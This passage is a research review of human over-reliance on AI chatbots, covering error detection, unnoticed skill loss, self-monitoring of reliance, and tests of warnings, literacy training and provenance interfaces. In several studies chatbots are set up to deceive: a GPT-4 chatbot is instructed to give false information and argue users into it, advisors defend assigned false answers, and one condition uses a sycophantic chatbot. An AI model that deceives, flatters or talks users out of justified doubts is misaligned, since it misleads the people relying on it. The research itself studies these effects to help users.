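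Several participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one also believed that Drew "learns and updates his sources". The researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so neither was evidence of honesty or learning. Inferring honesty from a correction makes sense with people, because someone who admits a mistake risks looking foolish and could often have kept quiet. If people avoid machines because they think machines can't learn, as Reich and colleagues found, a correction that looks like learning should reassure them.

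When the chatbot did not correct itself, some people drew very broad conclusions from the error. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie.

Sen and Lee did not test whether Drew deserved the extra credibility. The chatbot was the same in all three groups, and they did not measure the accuracy of its later answers. They conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but participants rated Drew's credibility only at the end, so it may have fallen in all three groups and fallen least when Drew made the correction.

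A chatbot that finds its own mistakes could still deserve more trust, but self-correction improves accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it makes wrong. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and it corrects ten of them without prompting, leaving ten errors. If it also replaces ten right answers with wrong ones, it has 20 errors again.

The conversations collected by Jones and colleagues show that an AI advisor's change of mind can be strong evidence that its original answer was false. The advisors abandoned their assigned answer in 8.0% of conversations when it was false, but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. However, the models were defending answers they would probably not have chosen themselves, and the sourdough question accounted for nearly half of these reversals. GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations. Ordinary chatbots also give up some right answers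 when challenged, so their reversals are much weaker evidence. Even from a genuine correction, a user learns mainly about the corrected claim and little about the next reply.

### Which apologies people prefer

Chatbots often apologise after a user points out an error. In the preregistered study *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people staged exchanges between a chatbot and a fictional user. The chatbot suggested stereotyped careers, invented a reference or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants compared three apologies, choosing between two at a time.

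| Apology | What it contained | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry" and the corrected answer | Chosen least often overall |
| Explanatory | A reason for the error as well | Preferred overall and for the wrong time |
| Empathic | An acknowledgement of the harm or inconvenience | Preferred for the stereotyped careers |

None of the differences for the invented reference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented reference or a stereotyped suggestion than after a wrong time. This is reasonable, because a chatbot that invents one source may well invent another, while a time-zone mistake is more likely to affect only questions about times.

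The explanations in the apologies also differed in how much doubt they should cast on the chatbot's other answers. The chatbot blamed the wrong time on a time zone. It explained the invented reference by saying that it generates text from patterns in its training data and doesn't check the text in real time, which would be a reason to doubt its other references too. Such an explanation can please a user even though it should make her more careful. In real use, she would also have to remember that the chatbot may have made the explanation up.

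Participants judged Alice's problem rather than one of their own, and the chatbot always fixed it. After the chatbot invented a reference, Alice accepted the replacement with "Yes, that sounds right." The study therefore shows which apologies people like, but not whether an apology makes them check the next reference.

### Learning where errors occur

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people care if an AI tool fails on simple or complex tasks. They had 577 American adults watch a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

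Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents would have had the best average return if participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Participants therefore bid cautiously, but they lowered their bids less for additional errors than they would have under this simple calculation. They also had to write the tool's instructions, so they may have doubted their own skill too.

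Errors on simple diagrams did not lower average bids significantly more than errors on complex ones (23 and 25 cents). This preregistered comparison combined bids for all kinds of diagram, so it can't show whether people who saw the tool fail on complex diagrams learned the more useful lesson and became especially reluctant to use it for those.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives a tenant 50 replies about local rules, 20 of them wrong, and rewrites 50 letters for her, two of them badly. After noticing some errors, she can doubt all the replies equally or concentrate her doubt on those about local rules. Either way, she flags 40 of the 100 replies, and within each kind of task she can't tell a faulty reply from a sound one.

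| Where she directs her doubt | Local-rule replies flagged | Letters flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Mostly at local rules | 70% | 10% | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |

A user who has learned which task produces more errors gets better at telling good replies from bad ones if she directs her doubt at that task. Doubting every task equally only makes her more suspicious, and she loses the benefit of many good letters.

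To learn such a pattern, she needs to find out which replies were wrong while she still remembers what she asked. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay more attention to this kind of learning. She also needs to know which replies were right, because a record of errors alone would make the chatbot look least reliable at the task she gives it most often. If she stops checking because she trusts the chatbot, she no longer gets this information.

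Noticing errors helps a user tell which later replies are wrong only if the errors follow a pattern she can recognise before she reads the next reply. If errors are equally common in every task, she is right to trust all the replies less, but that won't help her identify the wrong ones. A pattern may also disappear when the company changes the model or adds a search tool.

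## Recognising one's own growing over-reliance

A user who checks fewer of a chatbot's replies will find fewer errors and may conclude that the chatbot has improved. To avoid this mistake, users have to notice how often they check as well as how many errors they find.

### Judging a reply and judging oneself

| | Detecting a faulty reply | Recognising over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What she judges | One reply | Her own behaviour over weeks or months |
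| What she compares it with | Earlier statements, a source or her own knowledge | How she used to work, or how she manages without the chatbot |
| When she can find out | Often within minutes | Perhaps only when the chatbot is unavailable |
| Typical failure | She misses a wrong deadline | She does not notice that she has stopped looking up deadlines |

Spotting a chatbot's mistakes and noticing one's own over-reliance both depend on what a user expects from the chatbot, how closely she pays attention and how often she checks. She could still be good at only one of them. A retired lawyer may spot every legal error in a chatbot's letters without noticing that she no longer writes her own. A student may know that he uses a chatbot too much and still be unable to find the mistakes in its physics answers.

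In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) use "drift" to mean gradual changes such as delegating more and verifying less. They argue that users are probably unaware of these changes because each one is small. They also distinguish monitoring one's thinking from controlling it, since a person may sense that something is wrong and carry on anyway. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

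It is unknown whether people who catch more chatbot errors are also better at recognising their own over-reliance, because no study appears to have measured both skills in the same people.

### Finding fewer errors by checking less

Checking less can make a chatbot look better. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are wrong and a tenant catches 80% of the errors in the replies she checks. In one month she checks 50 of 100 replies, and in a later month she checks only 10 of 100.

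| | Checks half | Checks a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies, of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Replies checked | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong replies among those checked | 5 | 1 |
| Errors found | 4 | 0.8 |
| Errors that she never finds | 6 | 9.2 |
| Errors found per reply received | 4% | 0.8% |
| Errors found per reply checked | 8% | 8% |

The chatbot seems five times better in the later month if she divides the errors she found by all the replies she received. To estimate how often it is really wrong, she has to divide by the number of replies she checked and by her catch rate:

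error rate = errors found / (replies checked × catch rate)

This gives 4 / (50 × 0.80) = 10% for the first month and 0.8 / (10 × 0.80) = 10% for the later one. She probably doesn't know her catch rate, but if she checks equally carefully in both months, she can divide the errors she caught by the replies she checked to see that the chatbot's error rate hasn't changed. She also has to choose which replies to check regardless of how doubtful they look. If she checks only suspicious ones, the formula will overestimate the chatbot's error rate.

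A user can end up checking far fewer replies without ever deciding to stop. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are wrong, and she catches 80% of the errors in the replies she checks. Each month she checks ten replies for every error she found the month before. If she checks 50 replies in the first month and finds four errors, she checks 40 the next month and finds 3.2 on average. The number of checks falls by 20% a month, so after seven months she checks about ten replies, although the chatbot is wrong as often as before.

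Finding no errors in a few checks is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. Each check has an 8% chance of revealing an error, so a user who makes ten checks will find none 43% of the time (0.92 to the power of 10). With fifty checks, that falls to less than 2%. Someone who rarely checks therefore learns little about the chatbot's record, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, that record made no detectable difference to trust when participants received no feedback.

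Surveys about checking are usually too coarse to reveal such a decline. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The tenant would give the same answer in both months. High stakes prompted 38.9% of respondents to double-check, so a fall in checking could just mean that someone is asking less important questions.

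Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong answers a person adopts, so someone who accepts ten answers unread shows no over-reliance if all ten happen to be right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore suggests that high reliance with little verification may signal over-reliance even when the standard measures don't detect it.

### Frequent use, delegation, lost skill and attachment

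Several patterns of use can be mistaken for over-reliance or for one another, and each calls for different evidence.

| Pattern | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | The tenant asks the chatbot something every day | The number of conversations |
| Justified delegation | It rewords her letters, and she reads them before she sends them | The letters serve her purpose, and she has no need to practise rewording |
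| Loss of unaided skill | She can no longer write the kind of letter she wrote last year | Similar letters that she wrote without help, then and now |
| Emotional dependence | She feels distressed on evenings when she can't talk to it | Her mood and relationships with and without it |

Using AI often is weak evidence of over-reliance because so many people do it. According to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults use AI daily.

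Delegating work to a tool doesn't necessarily damage the user's skills either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The effect may depend on whether people expect to need what they hand over. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes three experiments, with 172 participants each, in which storing information externally improved immediate performance but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. The drop in scores almost vanished when participants had to use the external store but knew the test was coming.

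Being slower without a tool is different from having lost a skill. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, one participant expected that without a language model it "will take more time to do some of my tasks". That delay could reflect only the loss of a time-saving tool.

A user can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if every answer is right and they delegate no work to it. The questionnaire in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) therefore measures relational dependency separately from instrumental dependency, which concerns getting things done. It relies on self-reports, so it can miss dependence users don't recognise.

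### Losing a skill without noticing

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people lose access to a chatbot they have been using. In the best-controlled of its three experiments, 585 Americans passed a short test of easy fraction problems and then worked through 11 more. Some, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three final problems.

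People who were given the chatbot earlier solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77% (p = .019). The difference is small, but it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants reported how they had used the chatbot.

| How participants used the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
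| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants who asked the chatbot for answers did worst, but they had chosen to use it that way. The groups did not differ detectably on the first test, but it had only three easy problems. People who ignored the chatbot went on to do better than those who never had one, which suggests that they were better at fractions to begin with. The experiment also can't show whether the loss lasts.

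Growing over-reliance on a chatbot is hard to recognise because users' results improve while they have its help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Practice scores rose by 48% with an unrestricted chatbot, but the same students scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not recognise this decline. Its own experiment found that feedback on people's requests reduced how often they asked for complete answers. Users can find out whether they have lost a skill only by occasionally doing the task without help.

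### Using AI more often than people expect

People may also misjudge how often they turn to AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes without help. Each kind of task had an easier and a harder version, such as adding two numbers and adding seven.

In the first study, 498 American adults each did four tasks with a GPT-4o chatbot available on the same page. A task counted as done with AI if the participant sent the chatbot at least one message. A separate group read the tasks and chose whether they would do them alone or with AI. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take, and 1,001 were randomly assigned to do them either alone or with AI.

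| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 33% | 47% |
| Easier tasks done with AI | 20% | 38% |
| Harder tasks done with AI | 46% | 57% |
| Average time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Average time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual time saving was too small to distinguish from zero (p = .07). On the easier tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer. Participants predicted their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. They may have forgotten to count the time spent interacting with it. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the reply took another 37.6.

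The gap between 33% and 47% is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems. The two figures come from different people, so they can't show that anyone misjudged their own use. The first group was also asked how they would "prefer" to do each task, which is not quite the same as predicting what they would do. Someone may prefer to add 27 and 56 alone and still use a chatbot that is right below the answer box. Some participants wrote to the chatbot out of curiosity or to check their own answer, and this counted as AI use too.

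The study shows that people use AI when it saves them no time, which is a mild form of over-reliance if they wanted to save time. However, using AI for such a sum is not the same as adopting a wrong answer.

In Yu and colleagues' third study, 592 people first either did two tasks with AI, did two alone or filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so experience had made their judgement worse. The study measured this immediately afterwards, and the effect may have been inertia that would be gone by the next day.

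People can sometimes report their own chatbot use accurately. In the fractions experiment, 31 of the 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot had sent it no messages. But they only had to remember the previous 15 minutes. To compare her use this month with last spring, the tenant would do better to count the conversations in her chat history than to rely on memory.

### Misjudging AI-assisted work

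People who overestimate the quality of their work with a chatbot have less reason to change how they use it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants in the AI groups had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many answers they had got right. In the second study, the researchers offered a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI.

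| Group | Participants | Correct, of 20 | Estimated correct | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The paper emphasises that people overestimate their results with AI, but the group without AI overestimated theirs by just as much. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so the second study gives no evidence that ChatGPT caused the overestimate.

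However, participants who mostly accepted ChatGPT's answers may have overestimated their own scores simply because they expected too much of the chatbot. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 questions, but it averaged 13.7. When describing what they did, 59% reported relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

In both studies, participants who rated their understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20).

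Fernandes and colleagues come closest to measuring both skills in the same people. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, which shows how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC with ChatGPT was 0.62 in both studies, only modestly better than guessing. In the first study, this ability had almost no correlation with how much participants overestimated their overall scores (0.03). In the second, the correlation was weak (−0.16), and people with more of this ability overestimated slightly less. But these correlations do not show how the two skills are related, because someone can know her score exactly without realising that she has become too dependent on the chatbot.

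People who overestimate their own competence can rely on AI too little. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which such participants tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

Using AI can make people more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip and could look at a ready-made AI plan, from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step. When participants took the advice, their plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% when they declined it. However, only 15% of the plans made with the advice included the removed step, compared with 30% of those made without it.

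The 200 people in this study chose whether to see the advice, so other differences between them may have contributed to the result. Those who declined it never saw the incomplete list, so they could not have overlooked a gap in it. In a second study of 300 people, researchers assigned the advice at random, and it raised participants' confidence in the AI and in themselves. Feeling more capable after working with a chatbot is therefore not a sign that a user relies on it sensibly.

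Memory is also an unreliable guide to how much one relies on a chatbot. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a study in which people developed ideas with and without AI. A week later, they were worse at remembering where ideas had come from if they had used AI, especially when they and the AI had both worked on them. A tenant who wrote a letter with a chatbot may later believe that the main argument was hers when the chatbot supplied it.

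### What people do when they adopt errors

A user's actions may reveal more about her over-reliance than her feelings do. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people from two universities. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible false information and to defend it when challenged.

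The researchers measured over-reliance in the summary and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. In the survival task, they measured how much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it. Software then divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers identified five patterns.

| Behaviour | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance | Task |
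|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three and sometimes revised them | Trip |
| Starting | – | Read the task carefully first | Summary and trip |
| Consulting | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items alone | Survival |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Changed particular words and phrases | Summary |
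| Doubting | Hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – | Survival |

In the last pattern, people noticed a problem but still adopted the error. The chatbot might argue, for example, that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another recalled, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." These people raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error instead of checking elsewhere. Only nine participants showed this pattern, all in the survival task.

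It is unknown how well these behaviours would identify an over-reliant user. The software found 154 groups of similar behaviour. The researchers kept 54 whose link with over-reliance also held in data they had set aside, and only 18 of these had clearly high or low over-reliance. They consider their data insufficient for a predictive model. Most of the patterns appeared in a single task. Participants were told to use the chatbot and had 15 minutes per task, so frequent pasting may partly reflect hurry.

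Some of these behaviours are sensible with a more accurate chatbot. For example, pasting a correct list of opening times without editing it saves some typing.

### Whether reliance grows over time

Few studies have followed people long enough to show whether they come to rely on chatbots more. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them on AI. Those 21 relied heavily on self-reports and included a smaller proportion of longitudinal studies and experiments than the research on older technologies. The review's initial searches ended in August 2025, so it misses the newest work.

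*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) includes a three-week study of how often people asked AI subjective personal questions. Participants talked to a chatbot that was sycophantic (inclined to agree and flatter), balanced or challenging. Such questions became more common over time with the sycophantic chatbot (r = 0.62, p = .03). The increases with the challenging chatbot (r = 0.55, p = .06) and the balanced one (r = 0.40, p = .19) were not statistically significant.

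A direct comparison found no significant difference between the three groups' trends (p = .990), so the results don't show that flattery makes people more reliant. Personal questions may have increased similarly in all three groups, and asking more of them doesn't necessarily mean relying too much on the answers.

In *Tailored to you*, another study with repeated sessions, participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. They also felt closer to it and disclosed more. These attitudes might lead someone to check the chatbot's answers less, but they do not show that people adopted more wrong answers.

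*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) followed participants for seven weeks. Over four of those weeks, they did eight activities, such as crosswords and reading comprehension, with or without ChatGPT. They took standard ability tests before and afterwards. The researchers did not record what participants asked ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether participants handed over more of the work over time.

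These studies suggest that people may warm to a chatbot and ask it more personal questions within weeks, but none establishes that over-reliance grows. To test that, researchers would have to record the same people's use for months, periodically planting errors and asking participants how much they rely on the chatbot. The answers would also show whether the people who catch the most errors are best at judging their own reliance.

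### Signs a user can observe

Until such a study exists, users can watch for changes in their own behaviour. "Partly tested" in the table means researchers have linked the behaviour to worse results but have not shown that people can use it to recognise their own over-reliance.

| Sign | How to observe it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking less at equal stakes | Compare how many replies about rent or health she checked this month and last | Untested as a warning sign |
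| Turning to the chatbot before trying | Notice whether she opens it before she has read the landlord's letter | Partly tested: people who read the task first adopted fewer planted errors |
| Asking for finished answers | Look through the chat history for requests for answers and for explanations | Partly tested: linked to lower scores without help, but people chose how to use the chatbot |
| Pasting long passages unedited | Compare what she sends with what the chatbot wrote | Partly tested, for unedited pasting in one task |
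| Dropping a doubt after the chatbot defends its answer | Ask what new evidence changed her mind | Partly tested, with nine people in one task |
| Being unable to explain an accepted answer | Close the chat and explain the answer to someone | Untested as a warning sign |
| Doing worse without the chatbot | Occasionally do a familiar task alone | Partly tested: experiments found losses in groups, but not whether individuals notice their own |
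| Rephrasing the same question, or growing more certain without new information | Reread a long conversation | Untested: Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose both |
| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Notice how an evening without it feels | Untested here, and a possible sign of emotional dependence, not of adopting errors |

Some indirect evidence supports checking for over-reliance by trying to explain a chatbot's answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study of 54 people in which 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model could not quote accurately from it afterwards. But someone who cannot quote an essay may still understand its argument. Being unable to explain an answer also does not always show over-reliance, since few people could explain everything they reasonably accept from a doctor.

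Checking less can also be a false sign of over-reliance, because the chatbot may have improved. The tenant can tell the difference if she records how many replies she checks as well as how many errors she finds. If her checks catch 80% of errors, finding one error in 50 checks one month suggests that about 2.5% of replies are wrong, while finding one in ten checks another month suggests 12.5%. If she remembers only that she found one error each month, the two months will look the same to her.

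## Training, warnings and interface aids

The tenant could take a class on checking replies, read a warning under each reply, or use a chatbot that shows which pages it has opened. Each of these should help her catch more faulty replies without rejecting more sound ones, and be worth the time it takes. Training should also leave her better at checking replies after it ends, and a warning should still work after she has seen it a hundred times.

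Blanchard and colleagues review research relevant to AI advisors that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees. They distinguish cues in the reply itself, such as sources or highlighted words, from knowledge that some kinds of content, such as policy rules or citations, are more prone to error. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. However, none of the reviewed studies compared a riskier kind of content with a safer one, so they can't show whether people reserve their doubt for the riskier kind.

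### Warnings on every reply

ChatGPT displays the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 medical students, who each diagnosed three invented patients. After each diagnosis, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why a different diagnosis was correct. Students changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They seldom followed the advice even without the warning, which left little for the warning to reduce. The researchers also made every case ambiguous, so the experiment measured persuasion rather than error detection.

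*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. The first tested the same warning with 603 American adults in six groups. Most groups read a one-sided article by ChatGPT claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The warning, placed after the article, changed neither people's trust in AI nor their agreement with the article's claims. A longer explanation of why AI text can be biased or false, placed before the article, lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence, but whoever writes such a correction must already know which claims are misleading.

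A different reminder worked better. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 397 people to answer two questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A second group saw advice with its lowest-confidence words in pink or red. A third saw advice that supported an answer without stating it.

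The table covers the law school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The d' values are calculated from the paper's rates, with a rejected wrong answer counted as a hit.

| Form of the advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
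| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

The highlighting and the implied answers made people follow less advice, both right and wrong. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people adopted (p = .04), and it took hardly any extra time. This evidence is still weak because each group made only about 170 of these decisions, no aid significantly raised the share of questions people finally got right, and none clearly improved their use of advice about the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

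### Warnings about typical failures

A more specific warning might tell the tenant that her chatbot often gets local deadlines wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this idea with simulated classifiers instead of chatbots in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite photographs or identify birds, and each person judged 30 items. Some had help from an AI that was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one set of five difficult items and 20% of another. The difficult items included two similar kinds of woodpecker, for example. For these items, some participants also saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

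Blanchard and colleagues write that these descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three tasks, but the original results are more modest. People with the descriptions were more accurate than people with no AI in two tasks, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of people who had the AI without descriptions. On the difficult items, the effect ranged from none to a significant gain for one set of birds. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The descriptions also made people rely more on the AI in every task, which helps if the AI is right on the items where they rely on it.

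To write such warnings, a company must measure where its system fails, and measure again when the model changes. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions of only the common or serious failures. This advice is harder to follow for a chatbot, which people ask about many subjects, from deposits to medicines, than for a program that only identifies birds.

### Links and marks on particular claims

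In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources helped people more than explanations did, but also slowed them down. When the chatbot gave no explanation, links added about 30 seconds per question if its answer was wrong and 11 seconds if it was right. People spent most of the extra time on wrong answers, where they needed it, perhaps because they were resolving conflicts between the answer and the sources.

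Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, link each claim to the calculation behind it. Their chatbot analyses records of visits to an online shop. If it writes that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their purchases, the user can point at the figure and open a panel. The panel shows that the system selected those users, found that 67.3% had put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The analysis tools record these steps as they run, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's later account.

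In the second of two experiments, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The researchers had planted errors in four of them. Two misreported a correct result, for example by changing "1,844 times" to "over 2,000 times". The other two came from calculations that left out a step. One of these gave the figure for all ages as email's share of traffic among people aged 45 to 70.

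A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the panel. When a statement was wrong, the interface used red to mark both it and the mismatch in the panel.

| What came with the statements | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
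| Panel, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, participants rated the wrong statements as more accurate than the correct ones. Participants with the panel rated the correct statements as much more accurate, but the red marks were always right, so they could have relied on the colours alone. No group saw the panel with its errors unmarked, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the calculation helps people find an error that the system has missed. It also measured how accurate statements seemed, not whether people flagged them or made better decisions.

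A real checker would make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are wrong, and a checker marks seven of the wrong ones along with five correct ones. A user who follows the marks misses three errors and rejects five correct statements. If she would otherwise have read the calculations herself and caught eight errors, following the marks saves her time, but she misses one more error.

People may also get worse at a task if they let AI do the checking. MIT News cites a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it.

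### Feedback on a person's own requests

Maier and colleagues told people about their own behaviour rather than the chatbot's. In their August 2026 experiment, 704 people in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones alone. Four of the five groups could use an assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only on request.

After each problem, two of these groups received feedback that a language model wrote from each participant's record. It described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problems. A bar showed how the work had been divided, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback did not tell participants how much help to request. Some participants also earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

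| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with the points scheme | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half. Both effects were significant in the preregistered one-sided tests (p = .026 and p = .030) but would narrowly miss significance in two-sided tests. The points scheme had no detectable effect on either outcome.

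The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit of requesting full answers. After requesting one, people requested the next in 56% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. But people who received feedback did not become measurably better at predicting their test scores, and they did only about as well on the final problems as people who had never had an assistant.

The researchers designed the assistant to give correct answers, so the experiment does not show whether such feedback helps people catch errors. The final test came right after practice, and nobody knows whether people would still ask for less help a month later.

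### Knowing about AI and judging its replies

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 final-year school students in Estonia either a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well, or a shorter text that only introduced it. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles and decided whether to use each solution. Half of the solutions were wrong.

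| Text | Adopted wrong solutions | Rejected right solutions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 56% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Full lesson | 49% | 37% | 0.4 |

The lesson did not significantly reduce how often students adopted wrong solutions, but it made them reject right ones more often (p = .025). Students who read it said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, yet the d' values, calculated from the group rates, suggest that they became more suspicious without getting better at telling right from wrong. With only 36 students, even the direction of the change in d' is uncertain. Those who read the lesson also spent only about four minutes on it.

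Longer, more practical teaching may do better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging replies and improving prompts on subjects not covered in the later task. After two days, they and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

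| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group's judgements of whether replies were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt (p = .012). This is promising, because incomplete prompts usually produced poor replies. But to protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not compare each judgement with the reply the pupil had read. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and the groups may already have differed in scientific ability. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

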